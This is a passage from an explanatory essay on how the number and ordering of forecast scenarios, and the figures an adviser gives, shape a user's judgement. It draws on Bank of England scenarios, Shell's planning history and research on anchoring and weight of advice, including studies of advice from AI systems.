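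This defence is reasonable but incomplete. The second and third years matter most to the committee, because a change in interest rates comes too late to affect inflation over the next few months. Two things that tend to rise together also need not rise in step in every plausible future, and the Bank's own usual assumptions, the ones in T, are not on the diagonal.

The Bank brought back a central projection in July, as Scotiabank (2026) noted. The July edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) describes it as a baseline that most of the committee considered reasonable. It combines the futures curve with moderate second-round effects, which puts it in the same cell of Taylor's table as T, although the Bank now assumed that these effects would last longer. The projection sits between a "milder" and an "adverse" scenario. In the milder one, oil is about 3% cheaper on average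 than in the central projection and gas about 6% cheaper. In the adverse one, oil is about 30% more expensive and gas about 60%.

In July the Bank included a milder scenario, with energy prices below the futures curve, so the combination it had left out in April became the middle one. The Bank again raised energy prices and second-round effects together, so the scenarios still ran in a single order from mildest to most severe. This time, though, it said which path was its baseline. Someone who always reads the middle scenario as the forecast would have been right in July and slightly wrong in April.

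An AI adviser can create a middle scenario in the same way, as in the water utility's four scenarios. The only scenario with new industry also keeps use per head flat. If new industry used the same 40 million litres but use per head fell by 1% a year, the total would be 145 million litres. If use per head fell by 2% a year, it would be 130 million. Both totals are in the large gap between the +20% and +60% scenarios. A planner who saw only the original list might conclude that new industry must mean demand of 160 million litres, because the adviser paired it only with the highest household use.

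### Position or plausibility

The April episode fits the idea that people take the middle scenario as the forecast, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that B was the most believable of the three. Committee members gave reasons for preferring B that had nothing to do with its place on the list. Lombardelli thought its outlook for both energy prices and second-round effects was more realistic than A's. Bailey told the press that B reflected a more cautious view than market prices did of how long the war would last and how long energy supplies through the Strait of Hormuz would take to recover. C was meant to be extreme. Taylor puts its energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile of what options prices implied at the time, so a sensible reader would have given it little weight wherever it was listed.

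A scenario may even be in the middle because its author found it plausible. People who draw up three scenarios often start with one they find believable, then add a milder and a more severe version, so the middle one is the most likely. Readers who know this can reasonably infer that the middle scenario is the author's best guess. In April that inference would have been wrong about the Bank as an institution, which had declined to name a best guess, but roughly right about its governor.

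Bailey's endorsement of B is a further complication. The Bank published the scenarios together with the minutes, and Bailey spoke to the press the same day, so journalists and investors had almost no time to form a view of A, B and C before they learned that the governor favoured B. Morningstar was reporting Bailey's own view when it said he put most weight on B.

Later events don't settle the matter either, because taking the middle scenario as the forecast can be a mistake in reasoning and still produce a better number than the alternative. By November energy prices had risen much further, and the committee raised Bank Rate to 4%. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) projects that inflation will reach around 5% by the middle of 2027, against 3.2% in B and 5.6% in C. Against that projection, B was far too low as a forecast, but T, the Bank's conventional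 baseline, was even lower.

In the November figures, energy prices were much higher than in July, yet the Bank still saw few signs of second-round effects. So far that combination resembles the lower left of Taylor's table, off the diagonal, where the Bank published no scenario. This may change, because the Bank expects such effects to take one to three years to appear.

A controlled comparison could separate the effect of a scenario's position from the effect of its plausibility. Investors would all read the same briefing, with the evidence on energy prices and wages and all nine combinations from Taylor's table, but without the committee's views. Researchers would then randomly assign each investor one of three commentaries, covering scenarios A, T and B; T, B and M; or B, M and C. B would be the most severe scenario in the first commentary, the middle one in the second and the mildest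 in the third.

Each investor would then estimate inflation in 2028 and 2029, when the paths differ most clearly. Investors couldn't simply pick the most likely scenario, because each group would have a different list. If a scenario's position has no effect, the average estimates should be about the same in all three groups. If people lean towards the middle, the group reading A, T and B should give the lowest estimates and the group reading B, M and C the highest. A further group could read T, B and M along with Bailey's stated preference for B, which would show how much an endorsement adds.

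The investors should also say separately what Bank Rate they would set. Two people with the same forecast could answer differently. The committee noted in its minutes that some members might prefer to act early as insurance against persistent inflation, while others might wait for firmer evidence. A commentary that includes C might also lead someone to set a higher rate without changing their inflation forecast.

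## How the number of scenarios changes judgement

An even number of scenarios leaves no middle one for users to take as the forecast. Charles Goodhart, an economist who sat on the Bank of England's interest-rate committee from 1997 to 2000, argued in *Should central banks abandon single point forecasts?* (2023) that central banks should replace single forecasts with scenarios of what might happen if conditions turn out better or worse. In a chapter for Aikman and Barwell's collection *The Bernanke Review* (2024), he discussed leaving out the central projection and publishing an even number of scenarios, reasoning that people shown a central path between two others are likely to concentrate on the central one and disregard the rest.

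Goodhart's argument is about readers, but the people who wrote the scenarios may also have believed in the middle one. Experiments in which researchers give readers a ready-made list can't detect this.

### One forecast or an even number

Goodhart grants that a single forecast is easy to understand and to check against what happened, and that busy politicians want one. In his 2024 chapter, he says it is also popular because people who base their own positions on the Bank's central projection can blame the Bank if things go wrong. But readers can't tell from a single path how far to trust it. Taylor points out that every conditional forecast is a "what-if" drawn from a range of possible outcomes, which is easy to forget when only one is shown.

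Goodhart considered a procedure in which the Bank would publish an even number of scenarios, such as two or four, with or without probabilities, and readers would have to think for themselves. He expected a "howl of rage" at the loss of the central projection and concluded that the idea was not politically feasible. The Bank published three scenarios in April 2026, so that publication did not test the effect of an even number.

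Removing the middle option causes other problems. David Aikman, one of the collection's editors, asks how anyone could hold the committee to account for its choice of scenarios. The Bank used to publish fan charts, which use shaded bands to show how likely different outcomes are, and over the years anyone could check whether inflation fell inside each band as often as it should. No one can check a scenario this way if it has no probability attached. Ben Nabarro, an economist at Citi, worries in the same collection that discussing a range of scenarios would make it easier for committee members to "duck" the main strategic questions. An adviser that leaves out its best guess also withholds evidence.

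In the water utility example, if the adviser presents only the two outer scenarios, −10% and +60%, the planner sees 90 and 160 million litres a day. Under the invented probabilities used earlier, this leaves out both the most likely figure, 105, and the best one to build for, 120. A planner who averages the two outer figures gets 125, which no scenario describes and for which the adviser gave no reasons.

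Showing all four scenarios avoids this, but +5% and +20% are then both in the middle. The planner can still pick one of them, or a figure in between, without thinking about what would cause it. An even number of scenarios has no single middle one, but scenarios arranged from lowest to highest still have a middle range.

### What Shell's planners learned

Much of the advice on how many scenarios to write draws on the experience of the oil company Shell, which has used them since the early 1970s. Business901, a marketing blog, quotes a typical version from the book *Scenario Planning: Managing for the Future*. It says Shell tried sets of four, three and two. Four encouraged divergent thinking, three led people to expect one to be the forecast, and two let planners develop two very distinct futures. The quoted passage does not say when Shell tried each number or how it compared them.

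Accounts by Shell's own planners are less clear-cut. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985), who led the early work for much of the 1970s, describes two sets of four scenarios. Shell's French company produced the first in 1970 by combining two uncertainties: how much natural gas would be available and whether France would liberalise its oil market. Wack found that combining obvious uncertainties in this way led only to simplistic and conflicting strategies. The later set, for the whole group, included a "surprise-free" scenario taken almost unchanged from existing plans. Senior managers found nothing in that set to act on either.

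In September 1972 Shell's planners presented six scenarios in two families. In the three A scenarios, oil supplies ran short and the world responded in different ways. In the B scenarios, supplies were sufficient. The planners thought the B scenarios implausible and wrote them to show managers how much would have to go right. One required three "miracles", including huge oil discoveries in every region at once. The presentation impressed top management, but Wack found that some months later no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on it. He later wrote in a note that six scenarios were "far too many" and complained that they had no proper names.

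Sources also disagree on when Shell issued its six scenarios. Harvard Business Review (2013) gives January 1973, with two more scenarios nine months later, while Davis (2002), in *Scenarios as a Tool for the 21st Century*, agrees with Wack on 1972. Davis, who then led Shell's scenario team, describes contrasting pairs in 1992, 1995 and 1998, and another pair in the set current in 2002. In the 1992 pair, the world embraced globalisation in New Frontiers and resisted it in Barricades. Shell also ran more than 50 workshops to help managers turn those two scenarios into strategy. If managers made better use of two scenarios in 1992 than of six in 1972, the workshops could be the reason.

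Shell's planners disagreed about how many scenarios to use. Bradfield (2012), in *Scenario success criteria*, a doctoral thesis that reviews the literature, reports that Wack firmly recommended three: a surprise-free scenario and two others that each portrayed a very different world. Beck, writing from experience at Shell, thought two were often "perfectly viable". Other authors in the review say two scenarios will look like "good" and "bad", that three will look like "low", "medium" and "high", or that five or six help people think strategically. Bradfield found no empirical evidence for any particular number.

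Practitioners' most common warning about using three scenarios is that managers treat the middle one as the most likely and disregard the others. That may be true, but Bradfield also cites surveys by Linneman and Klein in which companies wrote three scenarios on average and labelled them optimistic, most likely and pessimistic. Managers who focused on the middle scenario in these sets were reading its label correctly, so their behaviour is little evidence of how people treat three scenarios when none is labelled the most likely.

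Three scenarios also don't have to fall along a single scale. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) describes a set based on three aims that societies cannot fully achieve together: efficiency, social cohesion and security. In Low Trust Globalization, governments pursue efficiency and security. Open Doors combines efficiency with cohesion, and in Flags, security and solidarity come before efficiency. Each scenario favours two aims at the expense of the third, so none is a moderate version of the other two. An adviser could therefore list them in any order without creating a middle option.

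### A best case and a worst case

Experiments show more clearly how two scenarios affect judgement, at least when one is good and the other bad. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, gave 68 business students charts of weekly demand for six phones and tablets. The researchers generated artificial figures in which each product's demand varied randomly around 125 units with no trend, so the best forecast for the following week was always 125. Demand varied little for three products and a lot for the other three.

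One group saw only the charts. The other groups also read two short scenarios for each product, in either mild or strong wording, one suggesting higher demand and the other lower. All the students forecast demand, gave the probability that the true figure would fall within 5% of their forecast, and decided how many units to make.

| Group | Students | Mean absolute error of forecasts (units) | Expected sales from production plans (units) |
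|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 23 | 16.88 | 665.2 |
| Mildly worded pair | 23 | 24.27 | 628.4 |
| Strongly worded pair | 22 | 23.37 | 642.9 |

Scenarios raised the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between a forecast and 125, by around 40%. A standard forecasting program that used only the charts had an error of 10.67, lower than the students' error even without scenarios. The students still rated the scenarios as useful for forecasting, at more than 4 on a scale of 1 to 5.

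Scenarios did not make the students less confident either. The researchers used each stated probability to work out how much variation in demand the student was assuming. In 402 of 408 answers, the student assumed too little. The implied standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, averaged about 5 or 6 units in every group, whether the true figure was 12.5 or 25. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

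The researchers traced the larger errors to the last point on each chart. People tend to treat a random rise or fall as the start of a change. When the latest figure was 10 units above a product's average, students without scenarios raised their forecasts by about 10.6 units, and those with scenarios by about 15.2. Goodwin and colleagues infer that students followed the scenario that matched the latest figure and discounted the other. One phone's scenarios, for example, were that the economy might lift demand slightly and that a dispute with a supplier might reduce it. Demand had just dropped from 123 to 99, so the dispute would have seemed to explain the fall.

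This explanation fits the data, but the researchers did not measure how much attention students paid to each scenario. Two stories about change may have made change seem more likely than no change, and students may then have used the chart to decide its direction. The test was also harsh on scenarios, because the researchers fixed average demand at 125 in advance, so none of the stories could contain useful information. In real life, a dispute with a supplier would be a good reason to lower a forecast. The experiment therefore shows the effect of scenarios that add plausible stories but no evidence. A language model can easily produce such scenarios, because it can write a fluent account of higher or lower demand without knowing anything about the town.

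Students who had read scenarios made production plans with lower expected sales because the scenarios had worsened their forecasts. When the researchers replaced each student's forecast with the software's and kept the student's adjustment from forecast to production, the groups no longer differed significantly.

The experiment had no group with a middle scenario, so it can't show whether adding one would have helped. Schnaars and Topol's forecasters did have one, and they became more confident without becoming more accurate. Asking people to come up with their own reasons why an extreme outcome might happen can also backfire. In a note in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning*, Paul Schoemaker reports that doing so sometimes narrowed people's range of estimates, because they did not believe their own reasons.

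Seeing two opposing scenarios also changes how people interpret each one. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock market index, assuming a particular scenario would come true. Some saw only that scenario, and others also saw its opposite. People who saw both gave higher forecasts for the best case and lower ones for the worst, and were more confident in them. The opposite scenario should have made no difference, because a forecast of what happens if a factory opens does not depend on a scenario in which it doesn't.

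This result is compatible with the finding that scenarios leave people's ranges too narrow, because the experiments asked different questions. In the contrast experiments people answered "what would demand be if this happened?", while in the earlier one they answered "what will demand be?". A planner can exaggerate the difference between two futures and still be too sure which of them is coming. For example, a planner at the water utility who reads about shrinking demand just before the industrial scenario might estimate demand in the industrial scenario at more than 160 million litres, despite having no new information about industry.

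### How a list changes probabilities

The number of scenarios can also change how likely each one seems, wherever it stands in the list. Psychologists call this partition dependence, the tendency to spread probability evenly across whatever categories are listed. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003) demonstrated it with two versions of one question. Asking how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week suggests two possibilities, that it will or won't. Asking how likely it is that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven, one for each day. People's answers leaned towards one half in the first version and one seventh in the second.

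Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, propose that people start by giving every listed category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. This bias toward equal probabilities appeared across five studies, both for separate events and for ranges of a quantity. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but experts in decision analysis still showed it.

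A simple mixture captures the idea:

judged probability = (1 − k) × belief + k/n

Here belief is the probability the person would give if the list did not influence them, n is the number of categories, and k, between 0 and 1, is the weight the person puts on dividing probability equally among the categories. Suppose a planner believes there is a 5% chance that a large factory will open in the town. The values of k below are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

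| Categories listed | Equal share | Judged probability if k = 0.3 | Judged probability if k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 18.5% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 13.5% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 20% | 9.5% | 6.5% |

A short list of scenarios makes an unlikely future seem more likely than a long list does. If k is 0.3, showing only a best case and a worst case would more than triple the factory's perceived chance. Knowledge reduces this effect, and if it lowers k to 0.1, the difference in perceived chance between using two categories and using five shrinks from nine percentage points to three.

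An adviser can also raise the probability a user gives a future by splitting it into several scenarios. If the planner's three categories are a factory, steady growth and falling demand, the planner gives the factory 13.5%. If the adviser splits the factory into a chip plant and a data centre, two of the four categories involve new industry. Together they get 3.5% plus half of 30%, or 18.5%, although the planner's underlying belief is still 5%. Shell's 1972 set had a similar structure, since half of its scenarios assumed sufficient oil, which Shell's planners considered implausible. A manager who leaned towards giving every scenario the same probability would therefore have moved towards the view the planners were trying to discredit.

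Partition dependence pulls probabilities towards an equal share, so it does not always favour the middle scenario. If a planner gives the middle of three scenarios a 60% chance, the mixture with k at 0.3 reduces it to 52%, because an equal share is a third. A reader may therefore treat the middle scenario as the forecast and still give too much probability to the outer two. Asking people only which scenario is most likely would miss this second error.

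The research applies only loosely to scenarios, because it concerns categories that don't overlap and that together cover every possibility. Demand in 2040 will almost certainly not be exactly 90, 105, 120 or 160 million litres a day, so a planner must turn each scenario into a range before assigning it a probability. Adding "something else" would make the list complete, but people tend to neglect such a category. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people to estimate what share of a car's failures to start was due to each cause on a list. When the researchers removed several causes, participants should have added those causes' whole share to the category for all other problems, but they raised it by much less.

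### Four scenarios on two axes

The two-axis grid is a common way to produce four scenarios. In the version Bradfield describes, a team lists the forces that might shape the future, groups them, and picks two that are both highly uncertain and highly important. Each becomes an axis with an extreme at either end, and each corner of the square becomes a scenario. Because each axis has only two values, the grid has no central cell, unlike Taylor's three-by-three table for the Bank of England.

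Such a grid has no natural middle as a diagram, but readers may still see one, depending on what they need to decide. Suppose the utility's adviser puts new industry on one axis and household use on the other, where use per head either falls by 1% a year or stays flat. Demand at the four corners is then 105, 120, 145 and 160 million litres a day. A planner who has to choose a single capacity will put those totals in order, which places the two mixed corners in the middle. This is less likely when the corners call for different kinds of action. For example, new industry might need a large pipe to one site, while higher household use would put pressure on the whole network.

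Grids also depend on the two forces being independent. If the forces tend to move together, the two mixed scenarios become implausible, and only a mild one and a severe one remain credible. The four scenarios can then affect judgement much like the pairs in Goodwin and colleagues' experiments.

The choice of axes is another weakness. Van 't Klooster and van Asselt, whom Bradfield cites, observed scenario teams and concluded that the axes came from "social construction work" rather than a deep analysis of what mattered most. Bradfield suggests that the method is popular partly because it settles how many scenarios to write. It does so before anyone has asked how many different futures the evidence supports.

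### Whether long lists overwhelm people

Several writers Bradfield reviews advise against long lists of scenarios because too many overwhelm users and become hard to tell apart. This resembles choice overload, the claim that people choose less readily, or less happily, when they have more options. *When Choice is Demotivating* (Iyengar and Lepper, 2000) reports the best-known demonstration, in which about 30% of shoppers who stopped at a display of 6 jams bought one, compared with 3% of those who stopped at a display of 24.

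Later research did not find a general effect of that kind. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 conditions from published and unpublished experiments. The mean effect of a longer list was close to zero, but results varied widely. Some experiments found overload, while others found that people did better with more options. *Choice overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) pooled 99 observations and found that overload was more likely when the options were complex, the task was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or they wanted to decide with little effort.

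An adviser therefore can't justify showing three plans just by saying that people cannot cope with more. Even the smaller display in Iyengar and Lepper's shop experiment had six jams, and few strategic briefings would offer anything like the 24 in the larger one. But plans for a water system are much more complex than jams, and a planner may be unsure how to weigh cost against the risk of shortage, so overload could begin at a lower number. These experiments also studied how people choose between options, and did not measure whether someone who reads six scenarios forms a worse view of the future than someone who reads three.

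Wack's complaint about six scenarios was about how managers used them, which may depend more on the work each scenario demands than on the number of scenarios. Six detailed accounts of the economy, the climate and local industry are harder to compare than six one-line descriptions of demand in 2040. Shell's planners in France calculated that writing four scenarios in as much detail as an ordinary plan would almost quadruple their workload, which gave them a reason to keep the number down. A language model can write a fifth or a tenth scenario quickly and easily, but the planner still has to read it.

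## How numbers in advice anchor the user

Each scenario in a list usually comes with a figure, and even a single figure in an answer can shift a planner's estimate. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, demonstrated this with a wheel of fortune. Participants watched the wheel stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 in the group whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

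People can also anchor on a number they have worked out themselves. High-school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on, and 512 among those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 and so on. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman explain that students multiplied the first few numbers, which gave a larger result in the descending version, and then did not adjust upward far enough.

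A probability for one step can similarly distort a user's judgement of the whole scenario. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel that Tversky and Kahneman report, most people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times running from a bag that was 90% red than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The first bet has only a 48% chance of winning. Suppose an adviser tells the water utility that its +60% scenario depends on four separate approvals, each 80% likely. The planner sees only the 80% figure, but the chance of getting all four approvals is 41% if they are independent.

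In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) turned the demonstration into a standard method. A calibration group estimates quantities without anchors. The researchers then use the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers as the low and high anchors for other participants, so both anchors are values that some people would have given unprompted. The essay *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* describes the study, in which 156 Berkeley students estimated 15 quantities. On one question, the median answer was 800 miles without an anchor, 300 after the low anchor and 1,500 after the high one.

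### Why estimates move towards a number

The oldest explanation, insufficient adjustment, is that people start at the anchor, move away from it in steps and stop at the first value that seems plausible. A planner who finds anything from 100 to 130 million litres a day plausible would stop near 130 if they started from 160, and near 100 if they started from 90.

A rival explanation, selective accessibility, is that comparing a quantity with an anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor. A planner asked whether demand could reach 160 would think of factories, while one asked about 90 would think of efficient taps. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) say that other researchers' experiments have already refuted this explanation.

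Four preregistered studies with 898 participants also tested insufficient adjustment, the idea that people start from an anchor and stop adjusting too soon. If adjusting takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor, but the studies found no such effect. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing figures about half or twice the true length. Estimates averaged 1,567 km longer after the high anchors than after the low ones, and a time limit made no significant difference. However, this study is a weak test because people with the limit reported feeling no more hurried than the others, although they finished in about half the time.

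*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered project with 1,968 participants, found results that fitted adjustment, or noise in people's judgements, better than selective accessibility. Anchoring was stronger when anchors were more extreme and when people were under cognitive load (extra demands on their attention). It was weaker among people who felt they knew more about the subject.

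People may also treat the anchor as a hint. *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* points out that it would be strange for someone who knew Mount Everest was 29,000 feet tall to ask whether it was taller than 2,000. A participant who assumes the questioner chose a sensible number has reason to move their estimate towards it. Anchors also have a larger effect on estimates of how many babies are born each day, which few people know, than on estimates of the distance from San Francisco to New York. This fits with people treating anchors as hints, since they would rely on a hint more when they know less. Shoppers reason similarly when they infer what is normal from a shop's range.

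### How large the effect is

Anchoring has survived replication better than many findings in psychology. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found that high and low anchors typically move average estimates about 0.8 standard deviations apart. The effect remained large after a correction for publication bias, journals' tendency to publish positive results. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions as part of a project with 36 samples and 6,344 participants, and found anchoring again. However, *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* reports that the replication's effects were all smaller than the originals when measured in miles, feet and births per day.

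The effect depends heavily on how people encounter the number. A number that appears nearby, but that people aren't asked about, seems to have almost no effect. Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychology, cites a replication in which such a number moved estimates by only 0.04 standard deviations. A page number in an adviser's answer is therefore unlikely to change a demand forecast. Obviously random numbers give mixed results. Numbers from the wheel of fortune moved estimates, but two later experiments in which participants saw dice produce the anchor found no effect on the prices people would accept for goods. Unlike an incidental or random number, an adviser's figure for 2040 is one the user has asked for and has every reason to think relevant, so the studies that found strong effects are the better guide.

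Anchoring also affects legal decisions, such as the amount of damages or the length of a prison term. Palo Alto University's *anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* summarises a meta-analysis of studies on such decisions, which found an effect of 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in those without one. The second figure may be larger because comparing a high anchor with a low one combines the upward shift from the first with the downward shift from the second.

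An organisation probably can't solve the problem by choosing planners who resist anchors. Röseler, Weber and colleagues' *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that scores for individual susceptibility were mostly unreliable. The average effect of an anchor on a group is much easier to measure.

### Two measures and what they leave out

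The anchoring index compares two groups that saw different numbers:

anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. It is 0 if the anchors made no difference and 1 if the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which tests for anchoring inside language models, gives a human benchmark of about 0.49.

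Weight of advice follows one person who makes an estimate, sees advice and then makes a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A planner who expects demand to grow by 10%, reads advice of 20% and settles on 15% has a weight of advice of (15 − 10) / (20 − 10), or 0.5. A planner who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it scores 1. The score is negative if the planner moves away from the advice, and undefined if the first estimate already matches it.

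The anchoring index equals the weight given to advice, *w*, if everyone uses the same weight and the groups receiving high and low advice have the same first estimates. Each final estimate is (1 − *w*) × first + *w* × advice, so the two groups' final estimates differ by *w* times the gap between the two pieces of advice. However, a mean weight may come from a mixture of strategies, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* explains. If half of a group ignores the advice and the other half adopts it completely, the mean weight is 0.5 although nobody gave the advice half weight.

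Neither measure shows bias on its own, because good advice should change people's minds. If the planner's and adviser's errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

deserved weight = (planner's typical error)² / [(planner's typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]

where typical error means the standard deviation of each one's errors.

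| Adviser's typical error | Weight the advice deserves | A planner who gives it 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the planner's | 0.8 | Moves too little |
| Equal to the planner's | 0.5 | Moves the right distance |
| Twice the planner's | 0.2 | Moves too far |

In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the difference between two groups' median estimates was 0.36 times the difference between the numbers the wheel gave them. This ratio, the anchoring index, was entirely bias because the wheel's numbers were arbitrary and deserved no weight. If an adviser's figure deserves a weight of 0.3, an index of 0.36 is only slightly too high. The formula for the deserved weight needs care when a chatbot has drawn on the same published forecast as the planner, because their errors are then no longer independent and their agreement adds little evidence.

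By this standard, people often move too little. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. These descriptions may be wrong, so an adviser that sounds authoritative can gain more influence without becoming more accurate.

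In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw the answer and stated confidence of one of seven artificial advisers, and then gave a final answer. The researchers used a statistical model to calculate the best final answer for each judgement from everything the participant knew at that point. Participants relied more on better advisers but still gave their own judgement too much weight, even when the researchers told them their own accuracy and the adviser's. Their losses were especially large with the best advisers.

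### Experts who see an AI's estimate

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied professionals doing a familiar task. Twenty-eight pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an estimate from an AI image detector. The detector was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, the experts judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

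The mean weight of advice was 0.51. It was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. In a separate regression, the experts' first estimates had a weight of 0.55 in their final answers, and the AI's estimates had a weight of 0.44. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts could therefore partly tell good advice from bad, but they still moved towards bad advice.

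The 0.51 comes from a variant of weight of advice that ignores direction. It divides the distance the estimate moved by the sum of that distance and the gap between the final estimate and the advice. An expert who first said 30%, saw an AI estimate of 50% and then said 20% would score −0.5 on the usual measure but 0.25 on this one, as though they had accepted some of the advice.

Another problem is that everyone judged the images alone first and with the AI second, and no group judged them twice without it. An expert who overestimated the first time might have lowered their estimate on a second look anyway, which would have moved it towards any AI estimate that was close to the truth. Some of the apparent anchoring, and some of the gap between 0.74 and 0.30, may therefore come from experts reconsidering their first estimates. A better test would show different experts different AI figures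 for the same image.

The AI's estimates also reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. If the AI was equally accurate in both conditions, its advice deserved more weight under the countdown, because the experts were less accurate alone when hurried. That may explain part of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54, and why Röseler and colleagues found no effect of time limits when the anchors were poor guides to the truth.

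The experts' estimates improved, but their decisions did not. One kind of genetic test requires tissue with at least 25% tumour cells, so errors that cross this threshold matter more than others. In 67 of 560 judgements, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold, which corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. A water utility faces the same problem if it will build a new works only when expected demand exceeds a fixed capacity. A small shift in the forecast can change the decision if it crosses that threshold, while a much larger shift that doesn't cross it has no effect.

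General practitioners assessing cancer risk responded to AI in much the same way, with a mean weight of advice of about 0.54 (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022, *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, cited by Rosbach and colleagues). Both tasks are closer to measurement than to strategy, since a patient either has cancer or does not, and someone can count the cells in an image. But nobody can check a forecast for 2040 in time to change the plan.

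*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment that is closer to strategic advice. Sixty-nine people made forecasts and revised them after receiving a recommendation. The fitted weight on the recommendation was 0.65 when it came from an enterprise AI, 0.55 from a personal AI and 0.55 from a human expert. The 95% confidence intervals were each more than 0.3 wide and overlapped heavily, so the experiment does not show that people trust one source more than another. The usual weight-of-advice formula gave lower figures, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert, after the researchers excluded rounds in which the advice was close to the first forecast and limited scores to between 0 and 1. Weights from different studies are therefore risky to compare unless they were calculated the same way.

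People's opinion of an AI adviser is a poor guide to its influence. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared donation decisions made after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, and without any advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The chatbots also gave more facts and stated their opinions more often, yet donations did not differ between the three groups. Because donations depend largely on values and forecasts depend on beliefs, an adviser may shift a planner's estimate of demand without changing how much risk of shortage the planner will accept.

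### Remedies

A remedy for anchoring should make people rely less on bad figures without making them ignore good ones. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, which protected them from its errors but may have kept them from some of its benefits. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found that debiasing was associated with weaker anchoring, and *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found experimentally that debiasing reduced it. Neither result alone shows which debiasing technique an adviser's designer should choose.

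A common suggestion is for users to write down their own estimate before they see the adviser's. Research on advice almost always works this way, because weight of advice can't be calculated without a first estimate. All the participants in the studies that Bailey and colleagues pooled had given one, and they still moved between 32% and 48% of the way towards the advice. Without a comparison group that saw the advice straight away, those studies can't show whether making a first estimate reduced the advice's influence. The first estimate may also become an anchor, which Pálfi and colleagues name as one reason why people discount advice. Writing it down could therefore help a planner with a poor adviser but harm one with a good adviser. The clearest benefit is a record of how far the planner moved towards the advice.

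Tversky and Kahneman report that when people give ranges that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the true value falls outside about 30% of the time. They attribute this partly to people starting from a best guess and adjusting too little in either direction. A planner who writes down only a best guess may make the same mistake, so it seems sensible to ask for the low and high figures first.

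Considering the opposite means listing reasons why a suggested number might be wrong. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer found in 2000 that experts who did this anchored less. They based the technique on selective accessibility, reasoning that arguments against an anchor should bring to mind the facts the anchor had led people to overlook. Their result stands despite later evidence against that account, but the reason for it is less certain. The task needs to be specific, because asking people to invent reasons can backfire, as Schoemaker found. A water planner can more easily give a good answer to "What would make demand lower than 120?" than to "Why might this be wrong?"

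Seeing several estimates should weaken each one's influence, and the forecasting experiment offers some evidence that it does. When participants in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* received recommendations from two AI sources, they gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecast. The two recommendations shared the other two-thirds, barely more than the 0.65 that the enterprise AI had received alone. A second figure seems to reduce mostly the first figure's influence, not that of the user's own judgement. This helps only if the second figure adds information. Three answers from the same chatbot are likely to share the same errors, so a planner who counts them as independent opinions will give the chatbot too much weight.

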